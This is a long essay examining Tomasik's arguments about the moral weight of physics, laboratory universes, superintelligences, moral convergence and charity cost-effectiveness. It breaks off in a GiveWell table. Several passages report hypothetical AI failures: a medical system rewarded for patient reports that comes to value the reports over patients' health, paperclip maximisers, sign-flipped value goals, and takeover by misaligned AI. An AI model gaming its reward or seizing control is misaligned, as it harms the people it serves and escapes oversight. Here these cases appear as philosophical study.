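Success would also be hard to confirm. The black hole would give off a little radiation and vanish, and no signal from inside could reach the people who made it. Linde adds that they couldn't enter the new universe, draw energy from it or send its inhabitants an ordinary message. If they wrote on its surface while it was tiny, inflation would stretch the writing so far that the inhabitants would spend billions of years inside the corner of one letter. Only a message written into the constants of nature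 might survive.

Linde hopes that makers of new universes could choose their physical constants by starting inflation with the right temperature, pressure and surrounding fields. If inflation began at a low enough energy, the new universes would then all keep the same laws. With this much control, makers might be able to choose laws under which no life could arise. That would prevent minds from suffering in those universes, but anyone who worries about the welfare of electrons would still worry about whatever the universes contained instead. Tomasik asks how much control is realistic, and nobody has given a good answer.

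### Would new universes add suffering?

Tomasik argues in the same essay that creating universes would be very bad. One success would produce infinitely many universes, and random quantum events would set the starting conditions of each. Even if only one new universe in a trillion contained torture, infinitely many independent tries would produce torture infinitely many times. This follows from the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, which applies to independent events whose probabilities add up to infinity. Tomasik concludes that there would be infinitely many repetitions of the Holocaust, along with worse things.

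The same reasoning implies infinitely many happy childhoods. Tomasik therefore can't conclude from the infinity alone that creating universes is wrong, and he relies on moral principles as well. One is that creating a life of suffering is worse than failing to create a happy life. Another is that good ends don't justify terrible means. He also thinks that people in a position to create universes would have had fairly comfortable lives and would underestimate how bad extreme pain can be. A reader who rejects these principles and expects most lives to be good could use the same physics to argue for making as many universes as possible.

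Some people who work on the idea don't find it troubling. When the science writer Zeeya Merali asked Eduardo Guendelman, one of its architects, about its ethics, he compared makers of universes to parents, who have children knowing that their lives will include pain as well as joy. But parents can look after a child and know roughly what a human life is like, whereas a maker couldn't help anyone in the new universe or even learn that they existed. Sakai thought society should worry about the question, but not yet, because any experiment was decades away. When Tomasik asked about 100 people online, 37 favoured creating universes and 62 opposed it.

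Creating a universe in a laboratory would affect both sides of the comparison between physics and minds. A new universe like ours would contain some 10^80 atoms and have its own long empty period, but it would also contain people and animals. Someone who cares only about minds could therefore have strong views about laboratory universes without accepting any form of panpsychism.

### Does one more universe make a difference?

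Carl Shulman, quoted in Tomasik's essay, doubts that making universes matters in the way Tomasik fears. If infinitely many universes already exist, so do infinitely many instances of suffering and happiness. Making more universes could at most change the measure of these instances, roughly the proportion of reality that they make up. Physicists have no agreed way to calculate this measure. On some accounts, laboratory universes would not change it, and on others people could affect it more by other means.

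Guth argued that if inflation is already producing universes naturally, it multiplies them in a tiny fraction of a second, whereas a civilisation needs billions of years to develop. He saw no chance that laboratories could compete in number, unless a very advanced civilisation found a way to make the process more efficient.

Tomasik replies with two analogies. If reality is like an endless chessboard, adding squares leaves the same board, and Shulman is right. But suppose there is one bubble above every whole number, and someone adds a second above every multiple of 25. Mathematically, the infinity of bubbles is still the same size, yet it seems natural to say there are now more of them. Tomasik finds the bubble analogy more convincing but admits he could change his mind. He also notes that he might prefer people who aren't focused on suffering to believe Shulman, because they would then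 have less reason to build universes.

The bubble picture shows that proportions can change when the total doesn't, which Shulman already allows, but it doesn't show that a laboratory could change them by a noticeable amount. The argument for infinite suffering also contains a tension. One laboratory universe leads to infinitely many only if inflation, once started, continues forever somewhere. If inflation works like that, it has probably been producing universes naturally all along, and Shulman's objection applies. If it doesn't, and reality is finite, each new universe clearly increases the total, but only by a finite amount.

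Tomasik also considers the opposite project of slowing the natural production of universes. He has never seen anyone propose it and doubts that it is possible. Even if it were, he expects most civilisations would want more universes. He thinks increasing production would probably be easier than reducing it, because a process that nobody has tried to maximise is usually far from its maximum.

Shulman's objection also applies outside laboratories. If infinitely many regions have a vacuum like ours, changing the vacuum in one of them leaves infinitely many unchanged. The change would still matter to anyone who lived in that region, and perhaps to its electrons. But whether it would make reality as a whole better or worse depends on the same unsolved problem of measure.

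## What could a superintelligence do that chance would not do later?

People today know of no way to change how empty space behaves. Vacuum decay and laboratory universes would both need equipment that may never exist, and the best option might be one that nobody has thought of. So the argument for putting physics first depends on a superintelligence searching for options. In the Reducing Suffering essay, Tomasik uses old fears about particle colliders to show how many ways to change physics people might be missing. One fear was the strangelet, a hypothetical lump of quark matter that would absorb ordinary atoms and, in the worst case, squeeze the Earth into a ball about 200 metres across. A safety report found this virtually impossible at the collider in question, but a century earlier no physicist could have described the danger.

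The superintelligence would also have to find a change that needs no upkeep. Tomasik doubts that anything could manage every atom individually, because the manager would itself need many atoms. Such a manager probably couldn't last forever either. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), a study of how far a civilisation could ever travel or communicate, discusses schemes for getting endless computation from a finite supply of energy. Some of these need structures that grow without limit. The accelerating expansion of the universe seems to rule out such structures, because anything that drifts more than about 17.3 billion light-years away can never come back.

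### Rearranging matter

Tomasik also mentions milder options that don't change the laws of physics. If processes in the sun are more painful than those in asteroids, a civilisation could convert solar matter into heavier elements faster. If dense stars contain less suffering than diffuse ones, it could make stars denser. If energy is more painful than matter, it could slow down nuclear fission. He offers these only as illustrations, and nobody has evidence for any of these assumptions.

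The options can also conflict. Fusing hydrogen into iron turns just under 1 per cent of its mass into energy. Someone who did this to help the sun's atoms would make things worse if energy is more painful than matter.

Stars already make heavier elements, and many of them end as dense remnants, so engineering would mostly make these changes happen sooner. The smallest red dwarfs will burn for trillions of years, and engineering might bring the changes forward by that much. But minds could exist during those years too, so the physical changes would no longer have the advantage in duration that made tiny moral weights irrelevant.

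Stars are a small target as well. By Ord's account, 98 per cent of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or gas spread thinly between the galaxies. Matter itself makes up about 31 per cent of the universe's mass and energy, and nearly all the rest is dark energy. Everything that engineers could easily work with therefore comes to about

0.02 × 0.31 ≈ 0.6 per cent

of the total, and this share falls towards zero as space expands.

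### Landauer's limit

Temperature is another possible lever. According to Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information must release at least this much energy as heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. This gives:

- At 300 K, roughly room temperature: 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit
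- At 3 K, roughly the temperature of the radiation left over from the big bang: 2.9 × 10^-23 joules per bit

One joule can therefore erase a hundred times as many bits in deep space as in a warm room. Ord calculates that the background radiation will cool to its minimum temperature, 10^-30 K, in about 1.4 trillion years (Carroll's rounder figures make that temperature about ten times higher). A civilisation that waited until then could erase around 10^53 bits with one joule. Ord treats this as an upper limit, since hardware may not work at such temperatures and each erasure would warm the machine, which would then take a long time to cool. He also notes that other researchers dispute the benefit of waiting.

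Whether any of this changes the amount of welfare depends on how we measure welfare. If every erased bit carries a little welfare, cooling a computer from 300 K to 3 K multiplies the welfare per joule by a hundred. But if welfare depends on energy, cooling makes no difference, because one joule goes in and one joule of heat comes out at either temperature. Conservation of energy would then fix the total, as Tomasik suggests it might.

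Both ways of counting have odd results. If welfare depends on energy, a wasteful computer matters more per operation than an efficient one. If it depends on erased bits, a mind in agony would hardly matter when running on a reversible computer, which could in principle run it while erasing almost no information.

Conservation of energy is also less simple for the universe as a whole. Light loses energy as space stretches, and the total amount of dark energy grows with the volume of space. If welfare depends on energy, total welfare may be changing without anyone's help. But conservation would still prevent milder options, such as re-engineering a star, from changing the total, because the star and everything it gave off would have the same energy as before.

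### How much of the universe could it reach?

Expansion also limits where a superintelligence could act. Imagine a map that shows every galaxy at its present distance, and a light signal crossing it. The signal always moves at the speed of light, but the space that each centimetre of the map represents keeps growing. Once distances double regularly every 12 billion years, the signal covers only half as much of the map in each such period as in the one before. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2, so there is a point on the map that the signal never passes. Its distance from us is

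r = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to the end of time

where c is the speed of light and a(t) is the size of space at time t compared with today.

Ord puts r at 16.5 billion light-years. The radius of the observable universe is 46.4 billion light-years, so the share of it that anything sent from here could touch is

(16.5 ÷ 46.4)³ ≈ 4.5 per cent

The reachable region contains about 20 billion of the 400 billion galaxies in the observable universe. Ord used measurements published in 2016, but the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the boundary at the same redshift, about 1.8, and adds that most galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field image are already beyond it. The whole universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe, and if it is infinite, the reachable share is zero.

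A bubble of vacuum decay, growing at nearly light speed, could cover almost all of the reachable region. Rearranging matter would require ships, which have to stop and build things. Ships that averaged a tenth of the speed of light would reach a tenth as far in every direction, and so a thousandth as many galaxies, about 20 million.

Delay matters little at first. About three galaxies become unreachable every year, but after a million years the loss is only 0.02 per cent of those reachable now. It rises to about 20 per cent after a billion years and 80 per cent after ten billion. After roughly 150 billion years, a civilisation here could affect only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which includes the Milky Way and is held together by gravity.

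This is awkward for the civilisation that Tomasik pictures, which lets minds flourish almost to the end before it touches the vacuum. By then it would have lost all but about three billionths of the galaxies it could once have reached. To avoid this, it could send out ships early with instructions to act late. But many of the colonies could never report back. If ships travel at a fraction v of the speed of light, the share of colonies that can get even one message home is

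1 / (1 + v)³

According to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), this fraction is a half when v is about 0.26 and falls to one eighth as v approaches 1. A discovery made at home after 150 billion years also could not reach any colony outside the Local Group. Each colony would have to decide for itself which changes were improvements, and by then its values might differ greatly from those of the people who sent it.

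These limits don't give minds an advantage, since minds can't spread further than their ships. Ord's lower estimate is that the reachable region contains 10^21 stars, which together have roughly 10^78 atoms. Suppose that one project improved the welfare of all those atoms by 1 per cent, and another did the same for ten billion people. With w again standing for an atom's importance compared with a person's, the atoms would come first if

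w × 10^78 > 10^10, or w > 10^-68

That is only a hundred times higher than the threshold for all the atoms in the observable universe.

There is a limit to how far a civilisation can travel only if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, which depends on the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. For a cosmological constant, the ratio is exactly −1. Ord explains that if it stays between −1 and −1/3, expansion accelerates and the limit remains. If it is above −1/3, a civilisation could in principle reach any number of galaxies, although most matter might have decayed before its ships arrived. If it is below −1, expansion would eventually tear even atoms apart.

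Recent measurements leave room for doubt. *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, a Czech news article from Centrum.cz, reports that DESI's map alone departs from a cosmological constant by only 2.3 standard deviations, or 3.1 when combined with data from the afterglow of the big bang. The full analysis should appear in 2027. A study described in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026) rejects a November 2025 claim that expansion is already slowing. But the Dark Energy Survey's final results don't quite fit the standard theory either, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, mentions a remote possibility that the universe will collapse. For now, 4.5 per cent is the best figure available, but it is conditional.

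### Would chance do it anyway?

In the Reducing Suffering essay, Tomasik considers an objection that would apply even if a superintelligence could change the vacuum. If empty space keeps fluctuating forever, it will produce superintelligences by chance, just as it produces Boltzmann brains, and one of them will eventually do whatever ours might have done. A donor who helped create ours would then only have made the same outcome happen sooner.

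The premise has some support. Page argues in *Is Our Universe Decaying at an Astronomical Rate?* that unless the universe decays within billions of years, fluctuations will apparently produce infinitely many observers in any region that grows along with space. Nothing obvious stops some of them from being superintelligent.

By Carroll's method of estimating such waits, a one-tonne machine would take about 10^(10^71) years to appear. But in empty space it would have no stars to draw energy from and nothing to build with, so its equipment would have to appear too. If the machine and its equipment together had the mass of the Earth, the wait would be about 10^(10^93) years.

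Most superintelligences formed by chance would presumably have no interest in changing the vacuum. If only one in 10^1,000 did, the wait would be 10^1,000 times longer, but this would add only 1,000 to an exponent of 10^93.

This differs from the worry that someone elsewhere is already doing what we might do. *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, by Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, explores the ethics of a universe in which every possible history happens in infinitely many places. In such a universe, someone exactly like you is always rescuing a child exactly like the one drowning in front of you, but that rescue doesn't save this child. A superintelligence formed by chance, however, would appear in the same region of space as us and improve the same vacuum, so it could make our work redundant.

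### What is a head start worth?

Tomasik replies that acting first would still matter for an astronomical number of years. If a landlord is going to mend a dripping tap on Friday, a tenant who mends it on Monday saves four days of water. Similarly,

gain = improvement per year × years until chance would have made the same change

Suppose those years number 10^(10^93). As a share of the 10^(10^(10^56)) years that Tomasik gives the vacuum, the head start is

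10^(10^93) ÷ 10^(10^(10^56)) = 10^(10^93 − 10^(10^56))

This is so close to zero that the head start is negligible. Tomasik calls the years in which minds exist an "imperceptible blip" compared with the vacuum's lifetime, and by that standard everything his superintelligence could achieve by acting early is also an imperceptible blip.

But a share of the total is the wrong measure, because the donor is choosing between physics and minds. Compared with the 10^200 years allowed for minds, the head start is still enormous:

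10^(10^93) ÷ 10^200 = 10^(10^93 − 200)

So Tomasik's reply still works, but with a far smaller ratio than he started with. The new ratio is too small to outweigh a probability as low as 10^(−10^(10^55)) that virtual particles are conscious, so the sceptic who chose that figure should now put minds first. Someone who gives the vacuum a less extreme weight, such as 10^-1,000, should still put physics first.

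For vacuum decay the head start is much shorter, because a bubble can form without an agent. Zhang estimates that this would happen in about 10^920 years, long before a superintelligence would form by chance.

These calculations follow a single region of space, which may understate the gain. By the time a superintelligence forms by chance, the space that ours could once have reached will have expanded into an immense number of separate regions, and the new superintelligence will be able to affect only its own. Others will form elsewhere, but like natural bubbles of decay, they will be too rare to keep pace with the expansion. If our superintelligence changed the vacuum everywhere while the other galaxies were still in reach, and the new vacuum kept expanding, chance events would never change as much space. This argument fails if a horizon and the region inside it form a complete system, because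 there would then be only one region to count.

Tomasik also replies that if several permanent changes are possible, whoever acts first chooses among them. This argument doesn't depend on timing. How much the choice is worth depends on the chooser's values.

### The objection needs an active vacuum

Superintelligences can form by chance only if empty space keeps fluctuating. If Boddy and colleagues are right that it settles into a stationary state, no machine will ever form there by chance and make the same change our descendants could make. But there would also be little left to improve, because nothing in that vacuum would go well or badly unless an unchanging state can have welfare.

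A donor therefore can't assume that the vacuum is active when she counts its suffering and still when she counts her rivals. If p is the probability that it stays active, her expected gain is

p × (gain in an active vacuum) + (1 − p) × (gain in a still one)

The first gain is large but may be only a head start. The second lasts, but it may be close to zero.

Page takes the problem of Boltzmann brains as a sign that the universe may decay within billions of years. There would then be no time for a superintelligence to form by chance, but the long empty stage at stake would never happen either.

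Even in a still universe, a superintelligence could make things worse. Reducing Suffering describes a universe that would have become fairly peaceful if our descendants hadn't found a way to make it livelier, with more happiness and more suffering. They would have to change the vacuum itself, because Boddy and colleagues expect ordinary disturbances to fade. If the new vacuum stayed active, chance might eventually produce someone able to undo the mistake, but only after something like 10^(10^93) years of suffering.

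## How would a superintelligence with moral values differ from an arbitrary one?

Tomasik argues on Reducing Suffering that if physics allows several permanent changes, a superintelligence from Earth would pick the one it prefers, whereas one formed by chance would in effect pick at random.

Imagine three options that would leave the vacuum with 1, 5 or 9 units of suffering a year. A random pick gives, on average,

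(1 + 5 + 9) ÷ 3 = 5

A superintelligence that wants to minimize suffering would pick 1, which causes 4 fewer units of suffering a year than the random average. But one that values lively physics might pick 9, which causes 4 more. Tomasik regrets that he can't rule this out. He thinks many people would probably be glad to make physics larger and livelier, even though this would increase suffering.

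So having values doesn't by itself make an agent better than chance. Let q be the probability that a superintelligence from Earth would minimise suffering, and r the probability that it would choose the liveliest physics. Otherwise it picks the middle option. The expected suffering is

1 × q + 9 × r + 5 × (1 − q − r) = 5 + 4(r − q)

This is below 5 only if q is larger than r. Someone who puts q at 20 per cent and r at 30 per cent should expect 5.4 units a year. If she cares only about suffering in physics, she should prefer to leave the choice to chance.

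The average of 5 also assumes that chance favours no option over another, which is doubtful. By Carroll's method, the wait for a machine to form in empty space depends very steeply on its mass. A machine weighing 1 per cent less than a one-tonne machine should appear sooner by a factor of about 10^(10^69). The first chance-formed superintelligence to change the vacuum would therefore almost certainly be one that needed very little equipment, both for itself and for the change it made. Nobody knows which change would be easiest. If it is the option with 9 units of suffering, chance would produce close to 9, and even a superintelligence that picked the middle option would be a great improvement. If it is the option with 1 unit, a superintelligence that minimised suffering would do no better than chance.

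### If later agents can undo the change

The advantage of choosing well is permanent only if the change is permanent. If a later agent can replace it, the suffering-minimiser reduces suffering by 4 units a year only until the next superintelligence forms and makes its own choice. On the earlier estimate, that takes about 10^(10^93) years, a negligible fraction of the time Tomasik assumes the vacuum will last. If new agents keep arriving and each chooses at random, suffering over the whole period averages about 5 units a year, regardless of which agent acts first.

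However, some choices may be harder to undo than others. Agents that form by chance need a vacuum that fluctuates, so a change that made the vacuum completely still would leave nobody to reverse it. A hotter vacuum would shorten the wait for such agents. In Carroll's formula, the exponent of the wait is inversely proportional to temperature, so doubling the temperature would cut a wait of 10^(10^93) years to about 10^(5 × 10^92) years. If "lively" means hot, lively physics is more likely to be replaced, and a person who wants stillness has a better chance of making a permanent change.

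### What "arbitrary" covers

Tomasik's comparison is with superintelligences that form by chance, without makers or an evolutionary past. Their goals would depend on whatever arrangement of matter happened to appear. Nothing makes them likely to share any human's values, though a few would by luck, just as a few Boltzmann brains would have accurate memories.

An artificial system whose goals went wrong in training is arbitrary in a much weaker sense. If engineers reward a medical system whenever patients report feeling better, it might come to value the reports instead of the patients' health. Nobody chose that goal, but it is far from random, because it still concerns what people say about their feelings. A superintelligence with this goal might fill the galaxy with beings that say they feel fine.

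Simple maximisers aim for as much as possible of one thing. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. It might get this goal by accident, or somebody might specify it. Its choices would be fairly predictable. It would oppose vacuum decay, because paperclips need atoms that hold together, and it would favour a vacuum in which steel lasts forever. We can treat this as a random choice among 1, 5 and 9 only because we have no idea how much suffering such a vacuum would contain.

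A paperclip maximiser would also have a view on creating laboratory universes. Tomasik points out in his Reducing Suffering essay on the subject that many agents pursue goals by working out how their actions would change reality, and a new universe would be part of reality. An agent that learned to stimulate its own reward signal, however, might stop caring about anything else. The paperclip maximiser couldn't enter the new universe to build factories, but it could consider how often paperclips would arise there without them. If there were already infinitely many universes, it would also face Shulman's question of whether one more made any difference.

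An AI with more complicated goals might ignore other universes. Tomasik imagines one with the values of the United States military, which might want only to maintain American hegemony throughout the galaxy. Or it might realise that the United States would also exist in some of the universes it could create. It might then create them, or refrain because America would lose its hegemony in some of them. Such an AI's values aren't obviously either moral or arbitrary, and an agent that people build for a practical purpose could easily have similar ones.

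### Can intelligence and goals come apart?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A chess program, for example, scores each position and searches for moves that lead to high scores. If someone reverses the sign of the scores, the same program will search just as skilfully for ways to lose.

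Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, discuss the risk that an AI trying to maximise a detailed representation, V, of what humans value could end up maximising −V after a small and perhaps accidental change. An AI that knew nothing about human values couldn't do this. They report a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky to design AIs that never contain a complete representation of human values, so that reversing the sign of an AI's goal wouldn't make it aim for anything worse than death.

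Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and it leaves open which are likely. Moral realists, who think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone believes, can accept the thesis and still expect most capable agents to discover what is good and pursue it. The essay *a testable approach to ai value alignment* imagines that people in the 1800s build a superintelligence with their values, and it permits slavery as a result. The essay treats this as a sign that the usual idea of aligning AI with human values is missing something. Different agents might still converge on the same values through reasoning and evidence if a goal refers to something they can investigate.

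This argument seems right for an agent whose goal is to do what is good, because it can find out that it was wrong about slavery. A paperclip maximiser can also investigate its goal, but it will only learn how to make more paperclips. The argument gives us no reason to think it would start to care about slaves.

Philosophers describe the difference by saying that some agents want to do good *de dicto*, meaning that they want to do whatever turns out to be best. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the example of Alice, who wants to help the poor and believes that this is best. If she would still do that after learning that something else was better, she doesn't want to do good in this sense.

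Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that learning moral truths would be enough to change how people behave. On some theories, a person who believes that stealing is wrong must be at least somewhat averse to stealing. People might then avoid learning truths that would motivate them to act against their interests. On other theories, a person could sincerely believe that she ought to give to charity and feel no inclination to do it. A superintelligence could likewise avoid learning moral truths, or learn them and not act on them.

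Recent AI systems have persuaded some people that capability and goodness go together. One participant in *Dialogue*, a conversation about whether good is a natural abstraction, thought until 2012 that an agent superhuman in every cognitive domain would also be superhuman at morality. From 2016, systems such as AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, seemed to the participant to be strong evidence that strategic ability could exist without moral ability. The participant now thinks that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading language models grasped what it means to be good and stopped merely mirroring human values.

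These models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and their developers then trained them to behave well. So even if they understand goodness, they provide little evidence about a mind that forms by chance in empty space. Understanding what people mean by "good" is also different from caring about it, as the V and −V example shows. And human writing contains very little information about the welfare of the vacuum.

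### Would people's values converge?

A superintelligence from Earth might start with somebody's values and then reflect on them for a very long time. If all careful reflection led to the same values, the starting values would hardly matter. Forethought argues that such convergence is unlikely, even if everyone has a superintelligent adviser.

People with very different moral views agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these things help with almost any goal, so the agreement may end once technology lets people pursue exactly what they value. Someone who cares only about pleasure might turn herself into a being in constant, undifferentiated bliss. Someone who thinks a good life consists of satisfying one's preferences might object that this being has hardly any preferences to satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot in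 slightly different directions, who are still near each other after 10 metres but not after 100 miles.

If there are no moral facts, they see even less reason to expect convergence. Two people might agree that only pleasure and pain matter but still disagree about which physical structures produce the most pleasure or which unfamiliar experiences are best. Both questions have a huge number of possible answers. The problem looks worse for physics, where we don't know whether attraction feels better than repulsion. Two superintelligences with the same theory of welfare could rank the three vacuums in opposite orders.

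Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous blogger who was visiting Forethought at the time, is more hopeful. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* argues that people should leave most important decisions to AIs that think carefully about ethics and sometimes change their values as a result. The AIs would first have to show that they weren't scheming, were good at philosophy and could make smaller decisions well. If there are moral truths, the blogger guesses that such AIs would probably find them. If there aren't, the AIs could follow a compromise among the views that people would reach after ideal reflection. For example, if half of people would come to value total welfare, the AIs would give that view half the seats in an imaginary parliament.

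This proposal has a clear advantage for changing physics, because an AI that takes strange moral arguments seriously is more likely to consider the vacuum at all. But Bentham's Bulldog has to assume that the AIs' reflection would go well. A parliament also needs a rule for counting the votes of people who have never heard of the question, and the result may depend on how the AI explains the question.

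The possibility of convergence also affects how much a donor can achieve. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* considers someone who thinks humanity has a 10 per cent chance of flourishing. She might think the outcome depends on what people do. Or she might be 90 per cent sure that failure is inevitable and think that success is otherwise practically guaranteed, in which case her efforts would make little difference. On the essay's numbers, accounting for this uncertainty makes work on flourishing look about half as promising. The same reasoning applies to choosing a superintelligence for its effect on physics. If every reflective agent would end up wanting the same vacuum, there would be no point in trying to influence the superintelligence's initial values.

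### What human values might want from physics

A superintelligence could have sincere moral values and still choose a vacuum that Tomasik would dread. Suppose that each of the three options also contains some happiness:

| Option | Suffering a year | Happiness a year | Total if both count equally | Total if suffering counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Middle | 5 | 6 | +1 | −4 |
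| Lively | 9 | 12 | +3 | −6 |

Someone who counts happiness and suffering equally will choose the lively vacuum, and someone who counts suffering twice as heavily will choose the quiet one, even though neither is wrong about the physics. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) mentions a draft estimate that, given our uncertainty about ethics, bad things such as suffering should count for about 4 to 10 times as much as good things such as happiness. With those weights, the lively vacuum would need 32 to 80 more units of happiness than the quiet one to make up for its 8 extra units of suffering.

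Tomasik thinks that the more ways there are to change physics, the more likely it is that an ordinary person would judge at least one of them to contain more happiness than suffering. If each change had an even and independent chance of this, then with ten possible changes the probability would be

1 − (1/2)^10 ≈ 99.9 per cent

He finds this sad because people would then be more likely to expand physics, though someone who mainly wants more happiness would be pleased. But having more options also makes it more likely that one of them is very quiet, so we can't tell which side the number of options favours without knowing who is choosing.

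Many people also value existence, complexity, beauty or life for their own sake. Tomasik expects them to want more physics whether or not they consider its welfare. Curiosity and ambition could have the same effect. The physicist Brian Greene said he might have a little trouble resisting the chance to create a universe, and Linde joked that "We would be like gods!" Others might want more universes because those universes would contain more copies of themselves. However, most respondents to Tomasik's small online survey opposed creating universes.

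People may also give no moral weight to physics. Tomasik points out that people have gradually extended moral concern from their relatives to strangers and then to animals, a trend the philosopher Peter Singer calls the expanding circle. If it continued far enough, it might reach electrons. But Forethought notes that past progress often came because oppressed groups protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and people slaughter some 200 million of them every day. Electrons can't either, and anyone advocating for them wouldn't know what to ask for.

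A superintelligence that ignored the welfare of physics might still change the vacuum to get energy, protect its computers or preserve something beautiful. To someone who cares about that welfare, these choices would be little better than random, even though the agent had excellent reasons for making them.

### Could people with different values make a deal?

A superintelligence might serve many groups, and if they could trade, they wouldn't have to agree on what is good. Forethought compares this to a rich collector who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He can get most of them even if he owns only a tiny part of the world's wealth, because nearly everyone else would rather have his money. Similarly, if most people care only about minds, a small group that cares about the vacuum might buy the right to decide what happens to it.

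Such a deal would be hard between people who want a quiet vacuum and people who want a lively one, because a vacuum can't be both. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that two groups may gain less from trade if they value the same thing but disagree about what to do with it. For example, it is harder to satisfy two people who want to worship different gods than to satisfy one of them and an environmentalist.

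The groups could try to divide space instead. In one of Forethought's examples, people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and utilitarians get all the other galaxies within reach. But if one group set off vacuum decay today, the bubble would spread into everyone else's share. The groups would have to wait roughly 150 billion years, until the expansion of the universe had cut off the Local Group from the galaxies beyond it, before they could choose a different vacuum for each region.

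Dividing time is easier. Tomasik's idea of leaving the vacuum alone until minds are nearly finished is in effect a trade between people who care about the next few trillion years and people who care about what follows, but it doesn't settle what the vacuum should be like afterwards.

Bargaining also creates opportunities for threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her what she wants. Someone who cares about every cubic metre of empty space would be especially vulnerable, because one change to the vacuum could affect all of it. A superintelligence that didn't care about physics would have no reason to give in to such a threat, although someone else might still carry it out.

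### How much would arbitrary goals lose?

Many writers think that if a superintelligence with arbitrary goals took over, almost everything of value would be lost. MacAskill groups a takeover by misaligned AI with human extinction, as futures worth roughly nothing. But he also doubts that humanity would do very well if it stayed in control. Suppose that we have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding such a catastrophe, and that the future would then be 10 per cent as good as it could feasibly be. Removing the danger completely would gain

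0.2 × 0.1 = 2 per cent

of the value of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as possible whenever we do survive would gain

0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent

An arbitrary superintelligence might destroy nearly all the value we would otherwise get, but most of the possible value was likely to be lost even without it. MacAskill once estimated that the future, if we survive, would be less than 1 per cent as good as it could be. He later moved closer to 10 per cent, and now gives 5 to 10 per cent.

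Bentham's Bulldog is gloomier about a future that nobody guides by moral values. The blogger guesses that a reasonable compromise among moral views would have less than 10 per cent of the value of the best world, and that an unguided world would have less than 10 per cent of the value of that compromise, or less than 1 per cent of the value of the best world. On these guesses, the difference between moral and arbitrary goals may be smaller than the difference between a world where someone carefully pursues what is good and one where humans simply remain in charge.

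The loss would also be smaller if the arbitrary superintelligence or the beings it created had good lives. A paperclip maximiser might enjoy making paperclips, or create happy workers because they make more of them. Forethought adds that whatever future agents want, they will probably need to gain knowledge and build complicated things. If either is good in itself, even a paperclip maximiser will produce some value. But it will stop seeking knowledge when more knowledge no longer helps it make more paperclips, so it will gain less than a superintelligence that values knowledge for its own sake.

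Sotala and Gloor argue that the result could instead be much worse than an empty universe. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do that. A superintelligence that needed vast numbers of robot workers might therefore build them to feel pain. According to one psychological theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running from danger, while positive emotions encourage people to play and develop their abilities. If so, a superintelligence that wanted obedient workers might give them fear but not joy. It could also run detailed simulations of humans to study their psychology, or simulate the evolution of life, including the suffering of wild animals.

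A superintelligence with moral values could cause some of the same harms as an arbitrary one. If it cared only about humans, it might not mind whether its robots suffered. If it wanted to maximise happiness, it might decide that replacing robots that can suffer with ones that can't would take too long. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses the equivalent of 10^14 potential lives. A superintelligence that took this estimate literally could justify a great deal of suffering to settle space a minute sooner.

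Another worry is a superintelligence with goals that are almost right. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper sexual dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. A superintelligence that learned its values from human history might give too much weight to an idea like this and enforce it everywhere. Because it cared about minds, it would create many of them, so a small error in its values could cause more suffering than a paperclip maximiser would.

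Sotala and Gloor also describe an argument by Shulman for expecting more happiness than suffering. Suppose civilisations use 1 per cent of their resources to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible, and 0.1 per cent to produce suffering. If a unit of each takes the same resources, there will be ten times as much pleasure. Even a slight preference for kindness could therefore be enough for pleasure to exceed suffering. But the argument holds only if someone is free to act on that preference, and a single indifferent superintelligence that controlled everything might prevent this. Threats could also lead agents to produce more suffering on purpose.

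These estimates of loss cover only effects on minds. If Tomasik is right about how much physics matters, even a galaxy full of suffering robots would count for almost nothing compared with a permanent change in the vacuum. A paperclip maximiser that never changed the vacuum could then be better for physics than a moral superintelligence that valued complexity and chose the option with 9 units of suffering. The maximiser would be much worse than a moral superintelligence that studied the question and correctly chose the option with 1 unit. But to know which option was better, a superintelligence would have to find out what, if anything, makes physics go well, and it couldn't learn that from its good intentions.

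## What does concrete work for minds achieve?

A malaria charity can't rely on good intentions either, but it can find out whether fewer children are dying. GiveWell (2021), an American organisation that looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar, publishes estimates of what it costs to save one life. The November 2025 version of these estimates averages the grants it directed to four programmes from 2022 to 2024:

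| Programme | Cost of providing it | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | $6 per net | $5,500 |
| Preventive malaria medicine | $7 per child | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccines | $146 per extra infant vaccinated | $4,500 |
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child per year | $3,500 |

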